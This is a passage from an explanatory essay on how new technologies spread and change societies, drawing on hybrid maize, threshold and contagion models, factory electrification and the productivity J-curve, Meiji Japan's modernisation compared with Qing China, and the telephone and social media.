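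Sutch credits the early sales to persuasion. Henry A. Wallace had founded the company that became Pioneer and still had a financial interest in it when he became Secretary of Agriculture. His department's 1936 yearbook, which members of Congress handed out to farmers, advertised gains of "up to 35 percent". The company also offered some farmers free seed for half of their land. In return, it took half of whatever that land produced beyond the farmer's usual crop on the rest. It usually made this offer to one farmer on each lane and hoped that the neighbours would notice.

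Droughts in 1934 and 1936 then did more than salesmen to convince farmers of the value of hybrids. Iowa farmers abandoned 30 to 40 percent of their maize, but hybrids withstood the dry weather better. The head of another seed company recalled that in many parts of Iowa hybrids yielded about twice as much as other maize in 1936. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the trials also show that the hybrids' relative advantage was greatest when harvests were poor. Sutch admits that nobody can separate the effect of the 1936 drought from that of the yearbook published that year.

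The maize case is mixed evidence for the claim about pace, because the delay had both social and technical causes. Farmers waited for neighbours to try the seed and disliked giving up an old skill, but the early seed was also only slightly better, and breeders had not yet adapted it to most regions. A powerful official and a sales network probably also made adoption faster than it would have been on the seed's merits alone.

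### One threshold out of a hundred

If people wait for each other, the order in which they are willing to act matters as much as how much they want to. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. His main illustration was a riot, but he also applied the model to the spread of innovations, such as birth control in a Korean village, where women might wait to use it until some share of the other women did.

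Suppose 100 farmers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The farmer with a threshold of 0 plants the new seed without waiting for anyone. The farmer with a threshold of 1 then plants it because one other farmer has, and the farmer with a threshold of 2 plants it because two have. This continues until all 100 have adopted it.

If the second farmer's threshold is raised from 1 to 2, the first farmer still plants the seed, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so adoption stops at one person. Although 99 of the 100 farmers are the same in both groups and the average willingness is almost identical, an observer might call the first group progressive and the second backward.

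The general rule is r(t+1) = F[r(t)]. Here r(t) is the share of people who have adopted by time t, and F[r(t)] is the share whose thresholds are at or below that level. If 60 percent have adopted this year, next year's total is the share of people with thresholds of 60 percent or less. The process stops when the two shares are equal. Even a keen group can get stuck. If each of 100 people will adopt only after one other person has, nobody adopts.

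The seed company's offer lowered the threshold for one farmer on each lane by taking on most of the risk, so that farmer could plant hybrid maize without waiting for anyone else. The drought raised the expected benefit for everybody, which lowered many thresholds at once.

Granovetter did not test his model on real groups. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that the model's most striking result depends on people following their thresholds exactly. They gave each simulated person a small chance of acting too early or too late. In their formula, the chance of acting is 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))), where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage already acting and m sets how strictly people follow their thresholds. At m = 0.2, a person with a threshold of 2 has about a 45 percent chance of joining when only one person in the hundred has acted,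 so the gap that stopped the whole group is now easy to cross. This small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability.

Real farmers are surely closer to this second version. A missing adopter may delay adoption in a village for a season or two, but is unlikely to prevent it forever. Thresholds are therefore a better reason to expect uneven timing than to expect a useful technology to fail altogether.

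### When one contact is not enough

A disease or a piece of news can spread through a single contact, which sociologists call simple contagion. In complex contagion, a person needs to see several contacts adopt something before adopting it too. An example is the simulated Reformation that stalled around Wittenberg because each city needed two converted trading partners.

The difference changes which networks spread things well. If people's contacts are scattered at random, news travels far in a few steps, but two of a person's contacts rarely hear it at the same time. News travels more slowly in a clustered network, where a person's contacts also know each other, but people tend to hear it from several of their contacts.

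The sociologist Damon Centola tested this in an online experiment published in 2010. He recruited 1,528 people to a health website, gave them anonymous "health buddies" and randomly assigned them to a clustered or a random network. Everyone in a matched pair of networks had the same number of buddies. When someone registered for a health forum, their buddies received a message about it. On average, about 54 percent of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38 percent in the random ones, and registration spread about four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were more likely to register after a second message than after only one.

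Centola assigned people to networks at random, so similar tastes among friends cannot explain his result. The main problem with Ryan and Gross's interviews is that they cannot rule out this explanation. But registering for a free forum takes a few minutes, while a farmer who plants the wrong seed can lose a year's income.

Lori Beaman, Ariel BenYishay, Jeremy Magruder and Mushfiq Mobarak ran a trial closer to the farmer's problem in 200 villages in Malawi, published in 2021. They promoted pit planting, in which farmers sow maize in shallow pits that hold rainwater. In each village, government advisers trained two farmers to teach the rest. In some villages the advisers chose the two as they normally would. In others the researchers mapped who knew whom and chose the two using different models of contagion, including one in which each farmer had to learn from more than one person.

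Choosing well-connected farmers as teachers led to more adoption, and the results fitted a model of complex contagion, in which many farmers need several sources before they act. Without such targeting, adoption could stall at a very low level. The stalling is stronger evidence of complex contagion than the benefit of targeting, because well-connected teachers would also help under simple contagion, where one source is enough. A simple contagion should keep spreading, if slowly, even from a poorly placed start.

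Complex contagion also limits the effect of faster communication on adoption. A farmer can learn almost instantly that a method exists, but he may still not have two neighbours who have tried it.

### Has diffusion sped up?

Over the past two centuries, new technologies have reached countries increasingly quickly. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but newer technologies had shorter lags. This weakens any version of the pace claim in which social delay is roughly constant.

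The trend may look somewhat steeper than it is. Researchers can only measure the spread of a recent invention if it has already spread, so recent technologies that spread slowly are likely to be missing from the data. Researchers also measure the lag from invention, so it includes years when the technology was still poor or expensive, as early hybrid seed was.

In a 2018 paper, Comin and Martí Mestieri separated the date a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people use it afterwards. They found that over two centuries the gap in arrival dates between rich and poor countries had narrowed, while the gap in intensity of use had widened. A country can get its first tractors within a few years of its neighbours and still have very few per farm decades later. So diffusion to poor countries has sped up if it means first use, but they have fallen further behind rich ones in widespread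 use.

The widening gap supports the direction claim, because countries that were already rich made the most of each new technology. Something similar can happen within a country. *The Somewhat Flawed Theoretical Foundation of the Extension Service* notes that early adopters tend to have larger farms and higher incomes. When they produce more, prices also fall for farmers who have not adopted. Its strongest example is a mechanical tomato harvester in California, which only large growers could afford. Within several years of its release, 600 growers controlled a business that had supported 4,000, and thousands of farm workers had lost their jobs. The machine favoured growers who were already large, but the original growers seem to have gained little from it, because production moved to a different part of the state, where the soil and weather suited the new tomatoes bred for the machine.

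## Electric motors in factories

A technology can take decades to spread, even within one rich country. American manufacturers probably first drove machines with electricity in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power, but their productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses the reports of engineers and factory managers to explain the delay. Most of the benefit came from rebuilding the factory around the motor, and for years few manufacturers did so.

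### One engine for the whole building

In a typical steam-powered factory, a single engine drove all the machines. Belts connected it to line shafts, metal rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. More belts led from the line shafts to shorter countershafts, and from those down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done.

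The whole network of shafts and belts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use. Engineers estimated that turning the shafting alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a line shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. Belts reached the upper floors through holes in the ceilings, and fire could spread through the same holes.

Early electric motors were too weak to replace this system, since most delivered less than one horsepower. In 1885 Frank Sprague, who had worked for Edison, introduced larger, reliable motors. By 1889 factories had a little over 15,000 horsepower of electric motors, about 0.25% of their total capacity for driving machinery. Printers and clothing and textile makers were among the first buyers because they needed cleanliness and a steady speed.

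These buyers usually put the motor where the engine had been and kept the shafts, belts and rows of machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. This was sensible at the time because owners already knew how to run shafts and had to replace only the engine. But they gained little except access to cheap water power some distance away. A large plant that had to burn coal could usually drive its machines more cheaply with its own steam engine.

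In the 1890s some manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. This let them stop one department while the others kept working, and build factories in new shapes. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory had six wings at right angles to the main building. Belts from a central shaft could hardly have reached them. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel was at most about 3 percent of the cost of a product, so the saving was less than one percent of total costs.

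### A motor for every machine

The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled a shorter distance. With no shafts overhead, they could run cranes anywhere in the plant and let in daylight through the roof. The US Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its floor. A breakdown now stopped only one machine, and a growing firm could add a department without rehanging shafts.

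Unit drive also changed factory buildings. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, describe single-storey factories laid out in a line, whose walls could be lighter because they no longer had to brace heavy shafting.

Some engineers understood this early. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had often gained 20 or 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. Those who spoke at technical meetings were probably the enthusiasts, so the typical gain may have been smaller. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works told the same audience that he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

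Devine's figures for all American manufacturing show how long the national effect took to appear. The two productivity columns use estimates by the economist John Kendrick.

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
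| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Output per hour rose by 12 percent in the 1910s and by 72 percent in the 1920s. The electric share grew at about the same rate in both decades, so the number of motors cannot explain the difference. How manufacturers used the motors probably explains more of it. The electric share includes motors that still turned shafts, and Devine concludes that unit drive became the most common kind of electric drive only after the First World War. He inferred this from textbooks, machine designs and the supply of power, because nobody had counted how many factories used each system.

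### Why owners waited

Unit drive was expensive to install. A motor that drove a group of machines only had to meet their average demand, since they rarely all ran at full power together, but a motor on a single machine had to meet that machine's peak. So unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Devine thinks savings on energy, labour and materials probably made up for the extra cost in many plants.

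Existing factories were a bigger obstacle. David and Wright attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to plants built for steam or water power that still worked well enough. To get the full benefit of a new layout, an owner had to scrap a usable building. Firms building from scratch did not have this problem, and high investment in the 1920s produced many new plants. But a shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its line shafts until 1962.

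The machines, which toolmakers had designed for belts, also had to change. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models for unit drive. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than the older direct-current motors, but operators could not easily vary their speed. That mattered less once factories began using more specialised machines, which each needed only a narrow range of speeds.

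Finally, factories needed cheap power. In 1909 manufacturers generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity. Ten years later they bought electricity from utilities for 57 percent of it, because large new steam turbines had cut the utilities' cost of generation. According to David and Wright, politics also contributed, because utilities largely escaped regulation by town governments, which helped them raise money and build regional networks. Some utilities also supplied expertise. Detroit Edison, for example, lent manufacturers motors from 1905 and sent engineers to install them free of charge.

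Economists would call most of these adjustments complementary changes, meaning the new layouts, skills, rules and organisations that must be in place before a technology brings its benefits. They are the best evidence here for the claim that society determines the pace of change. But the turbine and the better motor were technical advances, so only part of the 46-year delay from 1883 to 1929 was social. That part is clearest after about 1901, when engineers already knew what unit drive could do but most factories still ran on shafts.

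### The productivity J-curve

By the late 1980s economists faced a similar puzzle about computers, which were spreading quickly while productivity grew slowly. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used electricity as a precedent. In 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50 percent.

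Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that part of such a slowdown is a measurement error. A firm that adopts a major new technology pays people to redesign its work and train its staff. Statisticians count the wages for this work as a cost, but mostly do not count the resulting know-how as output, so measured productivity dips or stalls. When the know-how later helps the firm make more goods, statisticians have no record of it as capital and attribute the extra output to higher productivity. The dip and later rise form a J on a graph.

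Suppose a factory's 100 workers make 1,000 chairs a year, or 10 each. For two years the owner takes ten of them off chair-making to rearrange the machines and teach new routines. Output falls to 900 chairs a year, and measured productivity to 9 per worker. But the ten workers have produced a new way of working, which took as much labour as making 200 chairs. If statisticians counted that as output, productivity would have stayed at 10.

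In the third year all 100 workers make chairs again and produce 1,200. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 9 to 12 chairs per worker. But if an investment like the new layout normally returns 20 percent a year, 40 of the extra chairs are the return on those 200 chairs' worth of labour. The true rise is from 10 to about 11.6, or 16 percent.

In their 2018 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a formula for the error in a whole economy's productivity growth. For one type of equipment, it is:

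true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Here λ/z is the value of equipment in use divided by its purchase price. A ratio above 1 reflects hidden spending and adjustment costs. The term zI/Y is the share of output that firms spend on the equipment, g_I is the growth rate of that investment, and g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock.

If firms make two dollars of hidden investment for every dollar they spend on the equipment, and that spending is 2 percent of output, the first two terms are 2 and 0.02. If investment grows by 30 percent a year and the stock by 10 percent, measured growth is too low by 2 × 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.8 percentage points a year. If investment then stops growing while the stock still grows by 10 percent, measured growth is too high by 0.4 points. The error disappears once the two grow at the same rate.

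The J-curve theory fits electric motors only in part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention electrification as an earlier example, but their estimates start in 1961. A J-curve occurs when firms pay for changes that statistics miss during the slow years, and many American manufacturers were putting those changes off. Others added motors to their existing shafts, which raised their capital without raising output much, but statisticians could count those motors. Much of the slow growth before 1919 was therefore probably real rather than a result of mismeasurement.

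### New layouts and new workers

Electrification counts against the claim that technology only strengthens existing trends, if the test is whether the trend was already under way. Output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years and then rose by half in a decade. David and Wright found that it rose most in the industries that electrified most. Factories also took a new form, since their owners no longer had to plan them around a central engine.

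The workforce changed too, though electricity was only partly responsible. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this flow, and new laws then ended it. After 1920, real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring, and workers changed jobs less often.

Electrified plants gave employers another reason to want reliable staff, because one careless worker could disrupt a fast flow of materials. The more technically advanced firms looked for people with a high-school education, who could read instructions and adapt as routines changed. David and Wright treat the change in the labour market as largely independent of electricity, and think the two together made the 1920s exceptional. If they are right, motors alone would have produced a smaller surge in productivity.

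### How much one example can carry

Economists often cite this case, most recently in arguments about AI, but some of its numbers are in doubt. Devine relies on Kendrick's 1961 estimates, as do David and Wright. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019), in *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy*, replaced those estimates with more detailed ones. They found slower productivity growth between 1899 and 1941 than Kendrick had, but confirmed that the growth was spread across many industries.

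*Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found that electric power gave no general boost to productivity and that the gains varied widely between countries. David and Wright put more weight on the similarities. In British manufacturing, growth in output relative to labour and capital combined rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937. But the American rate was above 5 percent in the 1920s, so even on their figures the same technology had very different results.

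The length of the delay also varied by country. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan's factories were already more electrified than American ones by 1930. Both countries could copy a finished technology, and many small Japanese workshops had never installed steam engines, so they had less to scrap. This fits Hughes's idea of momentum, since countries changed faster when they had invested less in the old system or could learn from others' mistakes.

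David and Wright warn against using the case as a forecast. Computers in the late twentieth century spread at nearly the same rate as factory motors had in the early 1900s, but David and Wright regard such statistical matches as more likely coincidence than evidence of a common cause. They argue that the history of electricity was a good reason not to give up on computers too soon, but not proof that a surge would come.

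Software needs no new buildings, which removes one of the main causes of delay in the American case. An office can install a program in an afternoon, while a manufacturer might wait twenty years for an old plant to wear out. But reorganising work can be slow even where no building is in the way. David and Wright describe how companies bought personal computers in the 1980s and often used them as terminals for their existing mainframes, much as the mill in Taftville had used its motor to turn old shafts. The computers improved documents and presentations but did little to change how people worked together.

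The J-curve research also suggests that software needs a great deal of hidden investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found substantial effects for software and smaller ones for computer hardware. After correcting for both, they estimated that American productivity was 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. The size of that correction is uncertain because they infer hidden investment from how far a company's market value exceeds its recorded assets, and that gap may also exist because the company has little competition or investors are too optimistic.

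## Japan after 1853

Japan's rulers had much less time to adapt to Western technology than American manufacturers, who could keep their old line shafts for decades and lose only some profit. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry sailed a United States squadron that included steam warships into Edo Bay, now Tokyo Bay, and demanded that Japan open to foreigners or risk war. Within 25 years the government that Perry threatened was gone, and the country's hereditary warriors had lost their incomes and privileges. This is probably the best historical case against the ceiling claim, because a long-established social order could not survive contact with a new technology.

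### From the warships to the last samurai revolt

The Tokugawa family had ruled Japan since 1603 as shoguns, military rulers who left the emperor as a figurehead. According to *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018), the shogun directly governed only about 15 percent of the country. About 260 lords held the rest as domains, each with its own taxes, laws and army. The samurai, a hereditary warrior class, received rice stipends and had the right to carry swords. The shogun's government, the shogunate, had banned Japanese ships from going abroad and allowed only Chinese and Dutch ships to trade at Nagasaki, the one major port open to foreigners.

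The shogunate gave in to Perry, and from 1858 it signed treaties opening more ports to trade and surrendering its right to set tariffs. These concessions angered many lords. In 1862 men from the domain of Satsuma attacked British nationals, and British ships then bombarded its capital, Kagoshima. In 1864 British, French, Dutch and American ships bombarded another domain, Choshu. Satsuma, Choshu and two other domains defeated the shogunate in 1868 and returned power to the emperor Meiji. The leaders of these domains had campaigned as enemies of the West, but they began copying it once they were in office.

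| Date | Reform | Connection with military or industrial technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1871 | Prefectures replaced the domains | A central treasury could pay for a modern army, a navy and railways |
| 1872 | Elementary schooling became compulsory | Scientific subjects took up at least 40 percent of class time |
| 1873 | A tax on the value of land replaced the tax on harvests | The revenue paid for schools, translations and foreign instructors |
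| 1871–73 | Men of all classes became liable for military service | An army with rifles needed many trained men more than it needed hereditary swordsmen |
| By 1877 | Samurai received government bonds in place of stipends | The state no longer had to support warriors whom conscripts were replacing |
| By 1877 | Samurai lost the right to carry swords | Very little, though the ban disarmed possible rebels |

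Many Japanese fought these changes. In 1873 and 1874 peasants revolted against the land tax, the schools and conscription. In some prefectures people believed that the government was taking blood from its subjects and sending it along the new telegraph lines to foreigners who drank it. In 1877 samurai in Satsuma, a region that had helped put the new government in power, led the last and best-known revolt, which the government crushed.

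### How rivalry can force adoption

*On Technological Determinism* (2015), by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, describes a mechanism that fits this case. When several societies compete for land, trade and security, and one adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger in war, the others can adopt it too or risk losing markets, battles and eventually their independence. Some adopt it out of fear, while others fall under the control of societies that already have it. Eventually nearly every society that is still independent has the technology, along with the taxes, schools and armies needed to use it. This can happen even if no ruler wants it, as long as each ruler wants to avoid defeat.

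Dafoe thinks this can reconcile determinism with the social shaping of technology, because each is right at a different scale. A historian who studies one town over ten years will find people choosing between designs and sometimes rejecting a machine. Over a continent and a century, competition eliminates many of those choices, and the course of technology looks much more fixed.

Koyama and colleagues note that before 1853, when foreign threats were mild, the shogunate had little trouble keeping foreigners out of Japan. Once Western navies could threaten the shogunate's capital, keeping them out became dangerous. Such threats also help explain why Ottoman sultans adopted better guns quickly but took centuries to approve a Turkish press. Milner and Solstad likewise argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states generally makes leaders more willing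 to speed up the adoption of technology, because they fear attack or coercion.

If the ceiling claim means that a society can always refuse a technology that threatens its way of life, Japan is a counterexample. Japan's experience is still consistent with the stricter claim that technology cannot replace or escape the human social network. A government sent Perry's ships and people crewed them, so one group of people forced another to reorganise. The Japanese then replaced the old ties between lord and samurai with new ones between officials, taxpayers and conscripts. But people were still in charge only in a limited sense, since no Japanese ruler could safely leave things as they were. Some writers expect similar pressure from competition between AI developers.

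### Translating the Industrial Revolution

Fear of defeat gave Japan's rulers a reason to adopt Western technology, but they also had to learn how it worked. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue that language was a major obstacle. They searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages and found that 84 percent of those published by 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic. Japanese translators produced just eight translations of Western technical books between 1500 and 1860.

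The Japanese language had no words for many of the things these books described. If each translator invented his own, readers would have to learn several terms for the same machine. In 1854 the Americans showed the Japanese a working locomotive and a telegraph, but for the rest of the decade the language still gained only about 100 new words a year.

Soon after Perry's arrival the shogunate founded an institute to produce dictionaries, and its first English–Japanese dictionary came out in 1862. Translators formed new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. In 1866, for example, Fukuzawa Yukichi combined the characters for "electric" and "message" to make *denshin*, the word for telegraph. The number of new words rose to around 500 a year, then to more than 1,000 after a larger dictionary appeared in 1871.

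The history of Japan's first cotton-spinning mill shows how slow the work was without such dictionaries. The lord of Satsuma had an English book about spinning, but his adviser Ishikawa Masatatsu could read Dutch but not English. The lord sent the book to Nagasaki for translation into Dutch, which took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired Ishikawa.

The government paid for much of the translation. Of the translators of technical books between 1870 and 1885 whom Juhász and colleagues could identify, 74 percent worked for the government. Private publishers had less reason to pay for a translation when a competitor could paraphrase it. By 1890 Japan's national library held 2,823 technical books in Japanese, up from 706 in 1880.

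To test whether this knowledge mattered, the researchers estimated how much each industry could learn from the Industrial Revolution. They compared the wording of 460 technical manuals in English with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. A program turned each set of texts into a list of numbers, one for each word or pair of words, with more weight for terms that appeared in few of the texts. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

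score = (P · M) / (|P| × |M|)

P is the list for the patents, and M is the list for an industry's manuals. P · M is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |P| and |M| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. A score of 1 means that the patents and manuals use the same terms in the same weighted proportions, and 0 means that they share no terms. The ten highest-scoring industries, mostly textiles and metal goods, scored between 0.082 and 0.146. The ten lowest, which included lead and tea, scored between 0.007 and 0.010.

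Juhász and colleagues then compared these scores with export growth in 37 countries and colonies between the early 1880s and the late 1900s. In Japan, an industry that scored one standard deviation higher increased its exports about 12 percentage points a year faster. In places that did not speak one of the four main technical languages, exports from higher-scoring industries grew about 7 points more slowly. The researchers present the places that did speak one of those languages as similar to Japan, but their estimates imply that exports from higher-scoring industries there grew less than one point faster. They suggest that the effect was larger in Japan because it had more to learn.

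The timing of growth is better evidence. From 1875 to 1880, Japan's high-scoring industries grew more slowly than the others. They began to grow faster than the others around 1890, once technical books in Japanese had become plentiful, and the difference was statistically clear by 1895. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports from 1868 to 1883. Their share rose steeply over the next 13 years and then stayed at around 60 percent until the Second World War.

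This makes it unlikely that free trade or the change of government was enough to industrialise Japan. The effect of translation is harder to separate from the effects of other policies that began to produce results in the same years. The scores measure what an industry could have learned, not what anyone in it read. Some of the best-trained engineers did not need translations, because the Imperial College of Engineering, founded in 1871, taught in English from British manuals.

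The other policies were also expensive. The government hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, and about 2 percent of its spending in 1876 went to paying foreign staff. Education took 11 percent of the budget in 1880. Most parents at first refused to send their children to the new schools, but between 1874 and 1890 attendance rose from 40 to 91 percent of boys and from 15 to 72 percent of girls.

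These were complementary changes on a national scale, and they support the claim about pace in the case of industry. The shogunate fell 15 years after Perry arrived, but manufactured exports did not start to surge until 30 years after his arrival, even though the new government was in a hurry.

### Was Japan already changing?

A defender of the direction claim can argue that the warships only accelerated changes that had already begun. *Averting a Great Divergence* (Koyama, 2020), a review of Peer Vries's book of that name, describes research since the 1960s that found widespread literacy and commerce under the shoguns. Many villagers made goods for sale and used money. Japan compared well with all but the most advanced parts of north-western Europe in literacy, life expectancy and the share of people living in towns.

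The economy's growth rate is less certain. Juhász and colleagues cite an estimate that income per person grew by 0.26 percent a year between 1721 and 1874, or about 50 percent in total. They also cite a critic who finds no direct evidence of the growth in manufacturing and services on which the estimate depends. Wages were very low throughout the period.

Some reforms that copied the West also began before 1868. The shogunate started to modernise its navy in its last decade and approved a plan for Japan's first railway. The Satsuma domain set up a cotton mill on its own initiative. Koyama and colleagues quote the historian W. G. Beasley's view that the shogunate's programme was a blueprint for the one the Meiji government later followed.

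But these projects came after Perry's arrival, so they are not evidence that Japan would have modernised without a foreign threat. The reformer Sakuma Shozan had begun planning earlier, under the slogan "Eastern morality, Western technology", but he was responding to Britain's defeat of China in 1842. Juhász and colleagues report that little came of such plans until the Americans arrived.

Existing literacy and commerce probably made Japan's later industrial growth easier. They do not explain why the domains and the samurai's privileges disappeared, since neither was on course to disappear before the 1850s. According to Koyama, Vries thinks Japan under the shoguns laid many of the foundations of later growth, but that sustained growth would have been impossible under its decentralised government. The direction claim therefore fits Japan's economy better than its political order.

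### China under the same threat

Qing China faced Western warships before Japan did. Britain defeated it in the First Opium War of 1839–42 and took Hong Kong, and British and French forces defeated it again in a war that ended in 1860. From 1861 Chinese officials built arsenals, shipyards and telegraph lines and opened schools of foreign languages. Koyama and colleagues describe these reforms as largely confined to military technology, with nothing like Japan's compulsory schooling or new system of land ownership. The authorities tore down China's first working railway, a 14.5-kilometre line at Wusong, in 1877 amid local unrest. In the war of 1894–95 Japan defeated China on land and at sea.

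China's losses fit Dafoe's mechanism, since stronger rivals punished a country that was slow to adopt new technology. But China faced the threat before Japan and began comparable reforms about thirty years after Japan did, so competition alone cannot explain the pace of reform. Popular hostility to new technology was strong in both countries, so it cannot explain the pace either.

China's example also counts against the idea that Japan succeeded because it was better prepared. In some respects China was further along the path Japan took after 1868. It already had a central government whose officials won their posts by examination, and no hereditary nobility.

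Koyama and colleagues explain the difference by the size of each country and the number of directions from which enemies could attack. Their model treats a country as a line of length L with a foreign threat at each end. A government's power is greatest at its base and weakens with distance. To protect everything except a short stretch of length d at each end, a central government needs this much power at its base:

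M = (T₁ + T₂)/2 + bL/2 − (a + b)d

T₁ and T₂ are the strengths of the two threats, a is the rate at which a threat weakens as it moves inland, and b is the rate at which the government's power weakens with distance. Tax revenue rises in proportion to L, but the cost of power rises with the square of M.

In an invented example, both threats are 10, a and b are 1, and d is 0.5. A country of length 4 needs power of 11, which costs about 30 per unit of length. At length 10 the cost falls to about 20 per unit, because more taxpayers share it. At length 60 it rises to about 25, because the government has to project its power so far. A medium-sized country such as Japan can therefore benefit most from centralising. China faced Russia on its land frontier and Western navies on its coast, and its rulers disagreed about which to deal with first.

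China's rulers also had less money to spend on reform. Juhász and colleagues estimate that by 1884 Japan collected about eight times as much tax per person as China. Sng and Moriguchi, in *Asia's Little Divergence*, suggest a reason that predates the Western threat. The ruler of a very large country cannot watch his officials closely, so he keeps taxes low and government small to stop them from exploiting taxpayers.

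Size is a plausible explanation, but Koyama and colleagues designed their model to fit outcomes they already knew, and there are too few countries to test it thoroughly. The Qing court was also cautious because it feared that reform would strengthen the provinces against it. After 1901 it announced reforms like Japan's, including new provincial assemblies. When soldiers mutinied at Wuchang in 1911, the assemblies helped bring down the dynasty by declaring their provinces independent.

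## Telephones, social media and video calls

Telephones, social media and video calls directly affect social networks in the narrow sense of ties between people. They have made contact almost free. If cost was what limited these ties, the tools should have changed how many ties people have, how close those ties are and whom they connect.

Forecasters have expected such changes since the nineteenth century. *Close and Far* (Fischer, 2021) collects some of their predictions. In 1881 people expected the telegraph to create a "kinship of humanity". Around 1900 they expected the telephone to "abolish loneliness", and for decades they hoped that telephones, cars and radio would keep young people on the farm.

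### Telephone calls to people already known

Claude Fischer, a sociologist at Berkeley, tested some of these ideas in *America Calling* (1992), a history of the telephone in the United States up to 1940, by which time most middle-class families had one. Fischer drew on telephone company records, advertisements, national statistics and studies of three towns in northern California (Reed, *Book Review*, 2000). His assistants also interviewed 35 elderly people in those towns, according to *10* (2013), a blog post about the book.

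Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2019), in *Disintermediating your friends*, summarise his main finding that the telephone made it easier to keep in touch with relatives in other towns, but Americans mostly called people they already knew. It increased contact within existing relationships and did little to change who dealt with whom.

Telephone companies had not planned for people to use the telephone socially. They advertised it as a practical tool until the 1920s, when they noticed that more Americans were buying cars than telephones and began to promote social calls. Reed takes this as support for Fischer's view that consumers ultimately decide how a technology is used.

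People saw each other more often because of the telephone, which made events easier to organise and led callers to organise more of them. *10* therefore describes Fischer's denial of any significant change in American culture as strange. The disagreement is partly about what counts as change, since people can meet their friends more often without making different friends. Fischer's evidence is also incomplete, because company records and advertisements do not show how many friends people had.

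Fischer reports a similar pattern for later decades. Americans' overall contact with friends and relatives has risen, but their in-person contact has stayed roughly flat. They also move house less often than they used to. In a survey around San Francisco, friends who lived more than an hour away were more likely to be emotionally close than friends nearby, probably because people let their less important distant friendships lapse. Mobile phones have not changed the general pattern much. *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment*, a review of research on the brain and social ties, reports that people use mobile phones mostly to contact those who live near them and whom they already see regularly.

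### The size of a personal network

Social media could have a larger effect than the telephone, because one post can reach hundreds of people at once. The psychologist Robin Dunbar has argued that the brain's capacity to keep track of relationships and the time they take both limit how many a person can maintain. Social media might remove much of the time constraint.

Dunbar describes a personal network as a set of layers. The innermost layer contains about five people someone would turn to in a crisis. The next contains about 15 close friends, including those five, and further layers contain about 50 and 150 people. Each layer is roughly three times the size of the one inside it. The layers beyond 150 contain about 500 acquaintances and about 1,500 people whose faces a person can put a name to.

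Dunbar (2016), in *Do online social media cut through the constraints that limit the size...*, used two surveys of British adults. The first covered 2,000 regular users of social media, who had an average of 155 Facebook friends. The second covered 1,375 professionals, whether or not they used social media, and they averaged 183. Only about one person in seven had more than 300. The regular users also reported an average of 4.1 people they could turn to in a crisis and 13.6 close friends, much the same as in studies of offline networks.

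The figures for the inner layers are better evidence than the totals, because a person can accept a friend request and never speak to the sender again. Adults aged 18 to 24 had 282 Facebook friends on average, far more than older people, but about the same number of close ones. The wording of the questions also seems to have affected the answers. Respondents in the first survey said that 28 percent of their Facebook friends were genuine friends, which would be about 43 people for someone with 155, or three times the number of close friends they reported. Dunbar also compared Facebook users with people in other studies, rather than following the same people from before they joined.

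The figure of 150, often called Dunbar's number, has a weaker basis. Dunbar first derived it in the early 1990s from data on other primates. Species whose neocortex (the outer part of the brain) is larger relative to the rest of the brain tend to live in larger groups. He fitted a line to this relationship and extended it to humans.

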